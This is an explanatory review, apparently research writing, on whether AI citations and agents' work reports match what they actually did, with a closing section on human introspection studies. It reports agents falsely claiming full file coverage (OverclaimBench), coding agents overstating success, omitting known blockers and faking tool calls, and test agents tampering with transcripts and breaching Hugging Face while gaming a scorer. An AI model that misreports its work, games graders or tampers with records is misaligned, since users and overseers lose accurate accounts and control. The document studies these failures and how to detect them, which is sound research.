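Most of these citations would look fine to a reader who clicked the link and skimmed the page, but the pages GPT-5.4 cited failed to support more than half of the claims attached to them. The paper calls the last column factual accuracy, but a claim fails if the cited page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain. This means a true claim fails if the model cites the wrong page for it.

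Cited sources supported a smaller share of claims when the agents were allowed to search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At every setting, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources, but the experiment doesn't separate this from two other possible causes. An agent that searches more may write a longer report with more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The researchers' program might also add to the drop, because it can assign one link to more sentences in a longer passage.

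Other tests give quite different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, while the best system on another benchmark reached only 65% for citation quality. Rates also depend on whether a study counts responses or individual statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which 50 to 90% of the responses from seven models lacked full support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support. Rates per response look worse because a single unsupported claim means the whole response lacks full support. If each of ten claims independently has a 90% chance of being supported, all ten will be supported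 only about 35% of the time.

Models also misdescribe papers they are given. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), researchers gave six AI systems papers related to research questions. The systems claimed 38 times that a paper nearly matched the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and 3 of the 12 correct ones. So they could often detect a misdescription they had just written, although the sample is small.

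### Where the errors enter

A deep research system often consists of several agents. Searchers find and summarize pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced citation errors through three open-source systems of this kind on 20 research tasks.

They start with a sentence in the final report that lacks support from its citations, and compare it with the material given to the agent that wrote it. If the material doesn't support the sentence, they call the error a hallucination. If the material supports the sentence but has no citation, the agent relied on uncited input. If the material is properly cited, the agent may have left out the citation or included only some of those needed. If the agent made none of these errors, the researchers move back to the agent that supplied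 the material and repeat the test.

Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports traced back to the orchestrator, and about 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations rather than invented content. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise made-up statistic attached to a real source.

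The 84.7% figure probably overstates the orchestrator's role. The search starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first error, so when a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the search counts only the orchestrator's error. In a separate test of sampled sentences, AI-Q's researcher made errors in 70.8% and its orchestrator in 30.9%.

Agents made the fewest mistakes when they summarized one document at a time. MS-Agent's searcher got 0.9% of the sentences in these summaries wrong, while AI-Q's searcher, which summarizes all the results of a query together, got 62.0% wrong. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving AI-Q's orchestrator verbatim extracts from single pages instead of the researcher agents' notes. In a separate trial, they told it not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, each change raised recall from about 65% to about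 70%. The standard errors were three to four points on each figure, so the gains could be due to chance.

### Citations attached after the answer

A page can support a claim even if the model never used it. The tenant's assistant might have stated the usual notice date from its training, then linked a page that happened to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It defines a citation as faithful only if the model had the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A reader who opens the page can check only whether it supports the statement.

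To test the third, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents, answer a question with citations. They then copied a few words of the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a document the model had not cited for them, and asked the question again. Such short phrases give no reason to cite the document. When the new answer repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time if it had earlier judged that document relevant but left it uncited, and 12% of the time if the document was unrelated.

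These figures don't show how often the model would have cited the altered document anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and also checked this. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still there.

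When the added words went into a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, the citation moved to that passage for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set of web pages. Without the added words, it never moved there. When the words went into a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, the new answer cited that passage somewhere 79 to 90% of the time. This is not strong evidence of post-rationalization, because the figure was 100% without the added words.

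Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. None did measurably better than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The study was large enough to detect an improvement of about seven percentage points. But it gave every model the same five passages, so the agents might behave differently when they choose their own.

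Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for the results. A model told to answer from the passages might cite the cartoon summary simply because it now contains the words. The moved citations show that matching words can decide which page gets cited, but the model didn't necessarily answer from memory. It could have taken the answer from the right article and then chosen the citation by its wording. The 14% figure also isn't an estimate of all unfaithful citations, because a citation that didn't move may still point to a page the model didn't use.

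Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the activations inside Llama-3.1-8B that lead it to add a citation. They gave the model a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, then copied activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed its tendency to cite. One important signal came from the word "Uganda" appearing in both the document and the question. The activations at the answer itself were not among the strongest influences. When the researchers strengthened the components that favour citing, the model added over 90% of the citations it had missed, and its accuracy barely changed. Citing and answering are therefore at least partly separate in this model, on short questions with one-fact answers.

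None of these experiments used a leading commercial model. The method of adding words could work on one because it needs only text, but van Dort and Heuss's method needs access to the model's activations.

If the guidance page settles the tenant's deadline, she has good evidence for the date whether or not the assistant used the page. But if she can't judge the page herself and takes the link as a sign that the assistant worked from it, it matters whether the assistant did. An agent's transcript may show that it opened the page, but not that the page shaped the answer. The same problem arises with reasons a model composes after answering.

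### Errors in the checks themselves

Both the AI judges and the people who check them make mistakes. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human assessors, using the labels full, partial and no support. When the humans worked alone, GPT-4o gave the same label as they did 56% of the time. It was also more lenient, finding no support in 18% of cases, against 35% for the humans. Agreement rose to 72% when other assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, perhaps only because the label influenced them. But another human judge, who reviewed 537 cases, agreed with GPT-4o more than with the first assessors, so the human labels weren't a reliable standard either. Hirsch and colleagues used a newer model as the judge, and it matched human verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences.

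Even experts often misjudge whether a claim is supported. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Four out of five of those claims contained a planted error, so someone who marked everything as unsupported would have scored about 80% if the only question was whether a claim had support. The specialists reached 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI systems. This suggests that people check claims better when they only have to assess evidence that has already been gathered.

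A citation that passes every check can still mislead, because the cited page may be outdated or disputed. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that AI search tools often cite sites where anyone with an ordinary account can post.

Citing several pages helps only if their information comes from separate sources. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) therefore groups cited pages by where their evidence ultimately comes from, and counts ten reprints of a press release as one source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy from another outlet.

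They also tested whether language models treat copies as extra evidence. They made up claims about invented people, so the models had no other evidence. One model, phi4, accepted 21% of the false claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. A note explaining that all three came from one wire story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the false claims after three copies and none when the note was included. But when the three reports used different wording, it accepted 36% despite a note that they were rewrites of one story.

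Readers rarely get such a note, and software can't always supply one. Metales and colleagues' detector, which looks for shared wording, linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals. It linked none of the 200 articles that each of three language models had reworded. If three property websites had each reworded the same outdated guidance page, the detector would probably miss the connection, and the tenant would seem to have three sources for her date.

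## Do AI agents' reports match what they did?

The tenant's assistant also told her, "I read all twelve files." Anyone with the transcript can check whether this is true without knowing what the assistant intended or whether 31 March is correct.

Claims about completed work are the easiest of the assistant's statements to check, because a program can search a transcript for the text of a file. Checking a confidence percentage requires a long record of past answers, and checking a citation requires someone to judge whether the page supports the claim.

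The transcript has to be complete, and the agent must not be able to alter it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in supposed isolation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game the test's scorer. Smyth and colleagues report that some of the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways to tamper with them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

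### A test with files to review

OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues released in September 2026, measures how often agents misreport how much they have read. In two of its five tasks, the agent reviews text, either 240 mathematical proofs awaiting approval or 519 documents it must use to plan a software team's next few weeks. The other three are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a check on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files) and a review of a company's cloud settings (100 files). Each prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped its review.

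The researchers planted one to four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. The agents could have read everything, because the researchers didn't break any tools or hide any files, and they kept each task small enough to fit in every commercial model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, for a total of 1,140 runs after Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three software tasks. A program counted the files each agent had touched, leniently requiring only one unique line per file. When an agent had missed at least one file, Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's final reply and report and judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it, or explicitly claimed to have read everything.

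Agents touched every file in 366 runs (32.1%). In the other 774, they explicitly claimed full coverage 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5% of the time and admitted it 19.6% of the time. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof but reported that it had read all 240 in full. On the same task, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 proofs line by line and that the main gap in its report was a large group it hadn't read.

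An agent can also mislead without writing anything false. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but it never opened 85 of those modules, and compiling a module doesn't show the agent what the module contains.

The models differed more in how they misled than in whether they did:

| Model | Touched every file | Claimed full coverage | Left gap unmentioned | Admitted gap |
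|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
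| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |

The last three columns are shares of incomplete reviews only. Grok-4.6 made the fewest false claims of full coverage, but it usually didn't mention the gap, so a user would have learned of it less often than with Claude Opus 5. Gemini's row covers only the two text tasks, which have the most files, so it can't be fairly compared with the other rows. Each commercial model ran in its developer's own software, and the instructions built into that software may explain some of the differences.

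### Missed defects

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. Most of this difference arose because the agents that made false claims read less. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the lines that revealed it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap in coverage missed the most defects, 76.8%, partly because admissions were most common in the proof task, where the defects were hard to find. But their users knew that the review was incomplete and could ask for the rest.

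An agent can read a file without checking it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a defective proof and asked for its approval, some replies restated the faulty step in its correct form, then declared that every step was justified. A transcript can disprove an agent's claim to have read a file if it shows that the agent never opened it. Here the transcript shows that the model received the proof, so it can't be used in the same way to disprove a claim to have checked every line. The researchers suspect that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory, but they haven't established this.

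An agent can read more by handing part of the work to subagents, which are other agents that it starts and directs. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues required the use of subagents in 600 runs and forbade it in another 600. There were 342 incomplete reviews without subagents and 195 with them. The share of incomplete reviews that claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap was higher with subagents, at 93.8% compared with 80.7%. Subagents still reduced the number of misleading reviews from about 276 to 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

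### How far the figures can be trusted

A file counted as touched if the agent saw at least one line of it, which probably makes the agents look better than they were. GPT-5.6-sol saw at least one line of each of the 240 proofs but only 57% of their lines, and its claim to have read every proof counted as supported. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent touched every file, it read less than half of the lines.

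The choice of tasks, however, pushed the rates up. Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler folders didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore describe long, tedious reviews, and an agent might have much less reason to stop early when reviewing the tenant's twelve leases. The researchers also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models.

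Using a model as the judge adds some uncertainty. Smyth and colleagues ran the judge eight times on each of the 774 incomplete reviews, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether a reply had claimed full coverage or just failed to mention the gap, which doesn't affect the total number of misleading reviews. Agreement between runs doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, because the judge could repeat the same mistake. The 32.1% figure doesn't depend on the judge, because a program identified which files the agent had touched.

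### Reports from real coding sessions

A test can't show how often agents misreport their work to ordinary users. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied sessions that software developers had recorded and made public. They sampled 435 reports and compared each with the preceding conversation and tool results. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, but not merely because it hadn't been tested.

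Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. The true share could be higher, because the researchers left some claims unresolved and still counted those reports in the total. The sample also leaves out private company code and most developers who don't publish their logs. OverclaimBench found misleading statements in 55% of all its runs, but it measured something different from Yang and colleagues, who counted errors about test results, causes and working features, as well as claims about how much the agent had done.

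In one of their cases, a developer's program kept failing because its database lacked some tables. The agent added calls to a routine for creating tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist". The developer restarted the program and got the same errors. The agent looked at the routine again only when challenged, and found that it discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment.

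Yang and colleagues count this as overstated success, since the agent had made a real change and then claimed a result that the change hadn't produced. With different facts, the same report could have gone wrong in other ways:

- If the agent had said that a check passed when the output showed no such thing, it would have misreported an observation.
- If it had repaired another database and credited the repair to this one, it would have misattributed its evidence.
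- If it had announced why the tables were missing without ruling out other causes, it would have given a faulty technical explanation.

The researchers classified 339 claims from a separate collection of cases in which a user had objected and the agent had conceded the point. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated success, 13.3% misreported observations, 12.4% gave faulty explanations and 8.3% misattributed evidence, with some claims in more than one group. An agent's concession doesn't establish what it believed when it wrote the report. The collection probably contains too many cases of overstated success, because users will easily notice a program that still crashes but may never notice a wrong file count.

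After a user objected to an incorrect claim, fixing the problem took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. Sometimes only the claim needed correcting, but in other cases the agent still had to do the work it had reported as done.

### Can a program find the false claims?

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra. It reads a report and the earlier transcript, picks out the checkable claims and looks for evidence for each. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

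They scored both on 2,356 claims. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that raised an alarm. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FaithDetector identified unfaithful claims with 90.93% precision and 86.98% recall, for an F1 of 88.91%. Its F1 on faithful claims was 97.21%. The average of the two F1 scores (macro-F1) was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline. Macro-F1 weights both kinds of claim equally, so a detector can't get a high score by accepting every claim when most are faithful.

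The separate figures are more useful to a user. FaithDetector missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, while the baseline missed two in five. In one case that only FaithDetector detected, the agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button instead.

About one in eleven of FaithDetector's alarms was false. For instance, it flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards. The command normally creates that file, and the human annotators accepted the claim. Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, in which case its real accuracy would be lower.

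### What developers have found in their own models

AI companies run similar checks before releasing a model and publish some of the results in a document called a system card. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for false claims that a task is complete. Anthropic also acknowledges in the card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

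OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so the lower count doesn't establish that Astra's reports were more accurate.

OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, so getting an agent to do more of the work evidently doesn't ensure that it describes the work correctly.

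GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is an obstacle that stops an agent from finishing. In a passage quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI writes that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company is investigating why. A developer has little reason to invent unflattering results about its own product, so this is good evidence that the problem got worse on OpenAI's tests, but weaker evidence of how often users will encounter it.

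### Does training reward the appearance of success?

Smyth and colleagues suggest that post-training is the cause. If a grader sees only the assistant's final reply, "I read all twelve leases" may earn a higher reward than "I read nine of the twelve", even when it is false, because it looks better. This hardly matters on a short task, where the model can easily read everything, but it matters more on a long one, where reading everything takes a great many tool calls and claiming to have done so still takes only one sentence.

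The same habit could develop even if the grader never rewarded a false claim. If every training task was easy enough to finish, "I read everything" was always true. A model that learned to report what it did would then behave the same way in training as a model that learned to always report completion. The two would differ only on longer tasks after release.

In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of a folder claimed full coverage about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. This would be expected if agents had learned to claim completion regardless of the work they did. Imitation might produce the same pattern, since people who write up a review seldom list the pages they skipped. OverclaimBench wasn't designed to test either explanation.

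Some evidence suggests that training can lead models to make false reports. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI knows how it trained o3, but it gave this explanation after the fact, without a controlled comparison. Yang and colleagues describe a case closer to an experiment. Developers trained a model called Qwen-AgentWorld to predict what an agent's tools would return, and it learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. These raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. Training on a judge's scores can therefore lead a model to add unfounded assurances, at least in a simulator. A direct test for agents would train two copies of one model, one with a grader that sees the transcript and the other with a grader that sees only the final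 reply, and then compare their reports.

### Rewarding an honest report

OpenAI tried to prevent such claims in GPT-5, a successor to o3, by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made fewer false claims than o3. In OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models still claimed full coverage in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews and misled in 93.6%. How much the training affected these models is unknown, because nobody tested them without it. The training may have taught them to admit that a task is impossible, but not that they stopped halfway through a possible one.

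Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the work. Suppose the tenant's assistant has read nine of the twelve leases. It could write that it read all twelve, that it read nine and left out three, or that it may have missed something. The work should earn the same credit in each case, but only the second report should get full marks for accuracy. The vague report has to lose marks too, or the model could learn to avoid false claims by saying as little as possible about what it did.

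A detector such as FaithDetector could supply these scores for large numbers of reports, but a model trained against an imperfect detector might learn to write false claims that the detector misses. Yang and colleagues leave open whether such training would make reports more accurate and whether it would cause agents to get less work done.

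## How well do people know the reasons for their own judgements?

A transcript can show that an agent opened twelve lease files, but not why it settled on 31 March. Similarly, a person who gives a reason for a judgement is claiming that something caused it, and nobody can check that by watching. Psychologists found a way to test such claims long before anyone tested the reasons that models give. They changed the supposed cause for some participants but not others, measured the effect on their judgements, and compared it with what the participants said.

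### Causes people denied and causes they made up

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments of this kind and added several of their own. In one, they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When they asked people directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

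In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read the whole scene. Others read it without a description of the baby's messy crib, without a description of the baby, or without either. The cuts made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, with averages less than 0.10 apart on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read about the crib said the description increased the impact.

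The researchers then showed the missing descriptions to the students who hadn't read them and asked what difference the descriptions would have made. These students predicted almost exactly the effects that the others had reported. Both groups were wrong in the same way, so reading a description gave people no better idea of how it had affected their judgement.

An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this more thoroughly. Women read a long file on a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five things: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her excellent grades, whether it said she had spilled coffee at the interview, whether it said she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how much each of the five had influenced each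 rating. Observers who never saw the file estimated the same influences from one-line descriptions. In the table, 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no correlation.

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' estimates | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers gave accurate reports about intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports had little or no relation to the actual effects, and the observers' estimates were about as inaccurate.

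Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain a judgement often don't observe the process that produced it. Instead, they infer what would plausibly cause such a judgement from theories they share with others in their culture. Their explanations are accurate when the real influence is an accepted reason for the judgement, as good grades are for thinking someone intelligent. They miss influences that aren't accepted reasons, such as when expecting to meet someone makes her seem more sympathetic.

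On this account, a stated reason can be correct even though the speaker never observed the cause. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose counting people as aware of a cause only if their reports are more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description of the situation. They don't claim that people's reasons are always wrong, or that nobody could do better with training or if questioned during the process.

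They also admit choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong. This biased the results less than it might have, because their predictions mostly failed. They found the effect of position by accident, in studies meant to test whether a garment's smell affects how people rate it.

### Objections to the tests

These experiments compare groups, so it is hard to say that any particular person was wrong about their reasons. In one of them, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon", then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the rate of expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. In explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs and gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, so any one student's stated reason may well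 have been the real one.

Another objection is that participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's data are undermined by demand characteristics, which are features of an experiment that suggest to participants what answer is expected. For example, asking whether a harrowing description had an effect suggests that it did. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded that this was possible, and that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

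According to the 1981 paper, the comparison with observers is also confounded. If one person looks out of the window and says it is raining, and another says the same after hearing the forecast, their agreement doesn't show that the first person was guessing. Similarly, the readers of the job file could have observed why they thought the applicant intelligent, while the observers inferred it. The ratings of liking are better evidence for shared theories, because readers who had observed the real influences on their judgements should not have made the same mistakes as the observers. But each correlation in the table is calculated from only five pairs of averages, one for each thing the researchers varied, so the low ones are imprecise. Critics who reanalysed the experiment found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons.

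According to a summary on PhilArchive, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had used the wrong statistical tests and stated their thesis in a form that no evidence could refute. The second objection has some force, because no single report can count against the thesis if a wrong reason shows that people lack access to their reasoning and a right one shows only that their theory happened to fit. The stricter test of awareness partly answers the objection, because it would be evidence against the thesis if people consistently did better than well-informed observers.

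### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson's paper became one of the most cited in the study of consciousness, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that no experimental programme had continued its work. They had already devised a method that could detect when an individual gave a false reason. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph, except on three of the fifteen rounds, when he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one. On some rounds, he asked participants for the reasons for their choice.

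The researchers analysed 354 swaps after excluding two people who saw through the trick because of a clumsy performance. Participants noticed only 46 of the swaps (13%) at the time. The researchers later revealed the trick and let those who said they had noticed something pick out the photographs they suspected. Even with a generous count of these later claims, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. When they had unlimited time to choose between two quite different faces, they immediately noticed at most 27%.

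The participants then explained choices they hadn't made. Some explanations were certainly confabulations, meaning sincere but invented accounts, because they cited a feature that only the rejected face had. A person who had chosen a blonde woman might say he liked her dark hair. Others could only refer to the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph was solemn. Many were too general to match to either face. Independent raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between those explanations and explanations of real choices.

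Johansson and colleagues suggest that people may also invent their ordinary explanations. The experiment can't settle this, because accurate and invented explanations may sound alike. The participants also had good reason for their false belief that they had been handed the photograph they chose, since people don't normally swap photographs while handing them over. But the result does mean that listeners can't identify invented reasons by how confident or detailed they are.

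Johansson told a digest published by the British Psychological Society that interviews with the participants had ruled out the possibility that they noticed the swaps but were too polite to say so. The researchers accept that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them, so the detection rates apply to people with no reason to be suspicious.

The effect occurs with more than one set of photographs. In three earlier computer versions, with about 20 participants each, people noticed 19% of swaps between abstract patterns, 32% between women's faces and 37% between men's faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) had shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents of the containers, then asked the shoppers to sample their choice again and explain it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches,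 and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. This study extends the finding to taste and smell, but the same group ran it, so it isn't an independent check.

### Reports made during a task

People do much better when they report what they are attending to at the time. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) starts from a model in which whatever a person attends to enters short-term memory and lasts only seconds unless it is stored more permanently. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem only has to put these contents into words, while someone who answers a question later has to retrieve them and may fill any gaps by inference.

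They argue that Nisbett and Wilson's evidence mostly comes from questions that participants could not answer from memory. In one study, a researcher told participants that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked them why. A participant couldn't remember why he differed from other people, because he had never made that comparison, so he could only offer a theory. The same was true of the students who had to say how a missing description would have affected them.

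The two sides also interpret a 1931 experiment differently. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord moving. Within 45 seconds, they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it, but fewer than a third reported that the hint had helped. Some had also seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that instead. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps mentioned the real hint. People who reached it in a single step may have had no intermediate thought to remember. This could explain why they left out the real hint, but not why others credited the useless one.

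People can accurately report the rule they are applying during a task. In a card-sorting experiment, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another experiment, the reasons participants gave fitted their choices on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. These experiments didn't test whether something unnoticed led people to adopt the rule, which is the kind of influence Nisbett and Wilson studied.

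Ericsson and Simon's model predicts limits to thinking aloud. Practice makes the steps of a task automatic, so an expert may have less to report than a beginner. People under heavy mental load tend to fall silent. A record of someone's thoughts is therefore better evidence that a reported thought occurred than that an unreported one did not. Asking people for explanations can also change how they think. When clinical psychologists had to explain their judgements while making them, they took two to three times as long and seemed to weigh the evidence differently.

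### Reports of current experience

Nisbett and Wilson agree with Ericsson and Simon that people know a good deal about their current sensations. Schwitzgebel (2008) disagrees, arguing in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* that people make large and lasting mistakes about their current conscious experience, even when they reflect calmly and carefully.

One of Schwitzgebel's examples is vision. The eye detects shape and colour precisely only in a central area of one or two degrees, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, yet people looking at a desk commonly say that they see a wide area of it clearly at any one moment. A person can test this by staring straight ahead and slowly bringing a playing card in from the side. Most people are surprised at how close to the centre the card has to come before they can tell a jack from a queen. Schwitzgebel suggests that people make this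 mistake because they move their eyes to whatever they ask themselves about. They look at the stapler and find it clear, then look at the pen and find it clear too, and conclude that both were clear at once.

He accepts that the card test measures what people can see, which may differ from what their experience is like. The brain might fill in detail that the eye hasn't supplied. This makes his thesis hard to prove, because there is no independent measure of the experience to compare with the report. His argument about emotion has the same weakness. He describes denying that he is angry about doing the dishes while his wife reads anger in his face, and he thinks she is right. But he could have looked angry without feeling angry.

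Schwitzgebel grants that some reports are about as secure as any judgement can be, such as a report of experiencing red while looking at a bright red object in good light. He also doesn't dispute the card sorters' reports. A person can know that she is considering the rule "small yellow circles" without knowing what it is like to consider it, or whether the thought comes with an image.

### Content, causes and traits

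Suppose a manager reads a job application and says, "I'm thinking about her degree. I rated her highly because of it. I always judge people on merit." The first sentence reports what the manager is thinking about, the second what caused the rating, and the third how the manager judges people in general. Each could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test.

A researcher could test the manager's report of what she is thinking by having her think aloud and checking her words against what she is doing at that moment, such as which page she is reading. This works best for thoughts that guide action and, as Schwitzgebel's examples show, less well for what an experience is like.

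To test a manager's claim that an applicant's degree affected a rating, a researcher has to change the degree and see whether the rating changes. One application isn't enough to establish this for an individual manager, but a long series can be. Researchers have compared the weight that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists say they give to each piece of information with the weight that best predicts their judgements over many cases. Almost all the studies found some match, along with serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that even the match comes from training, since these professionals learn explicit rules about what should count. They would credit stockbrokers with self-knowledge only if the weights they reported after judging stocks were more accurate than those they gave before seeing any, or than their reports of a colleague's weights.

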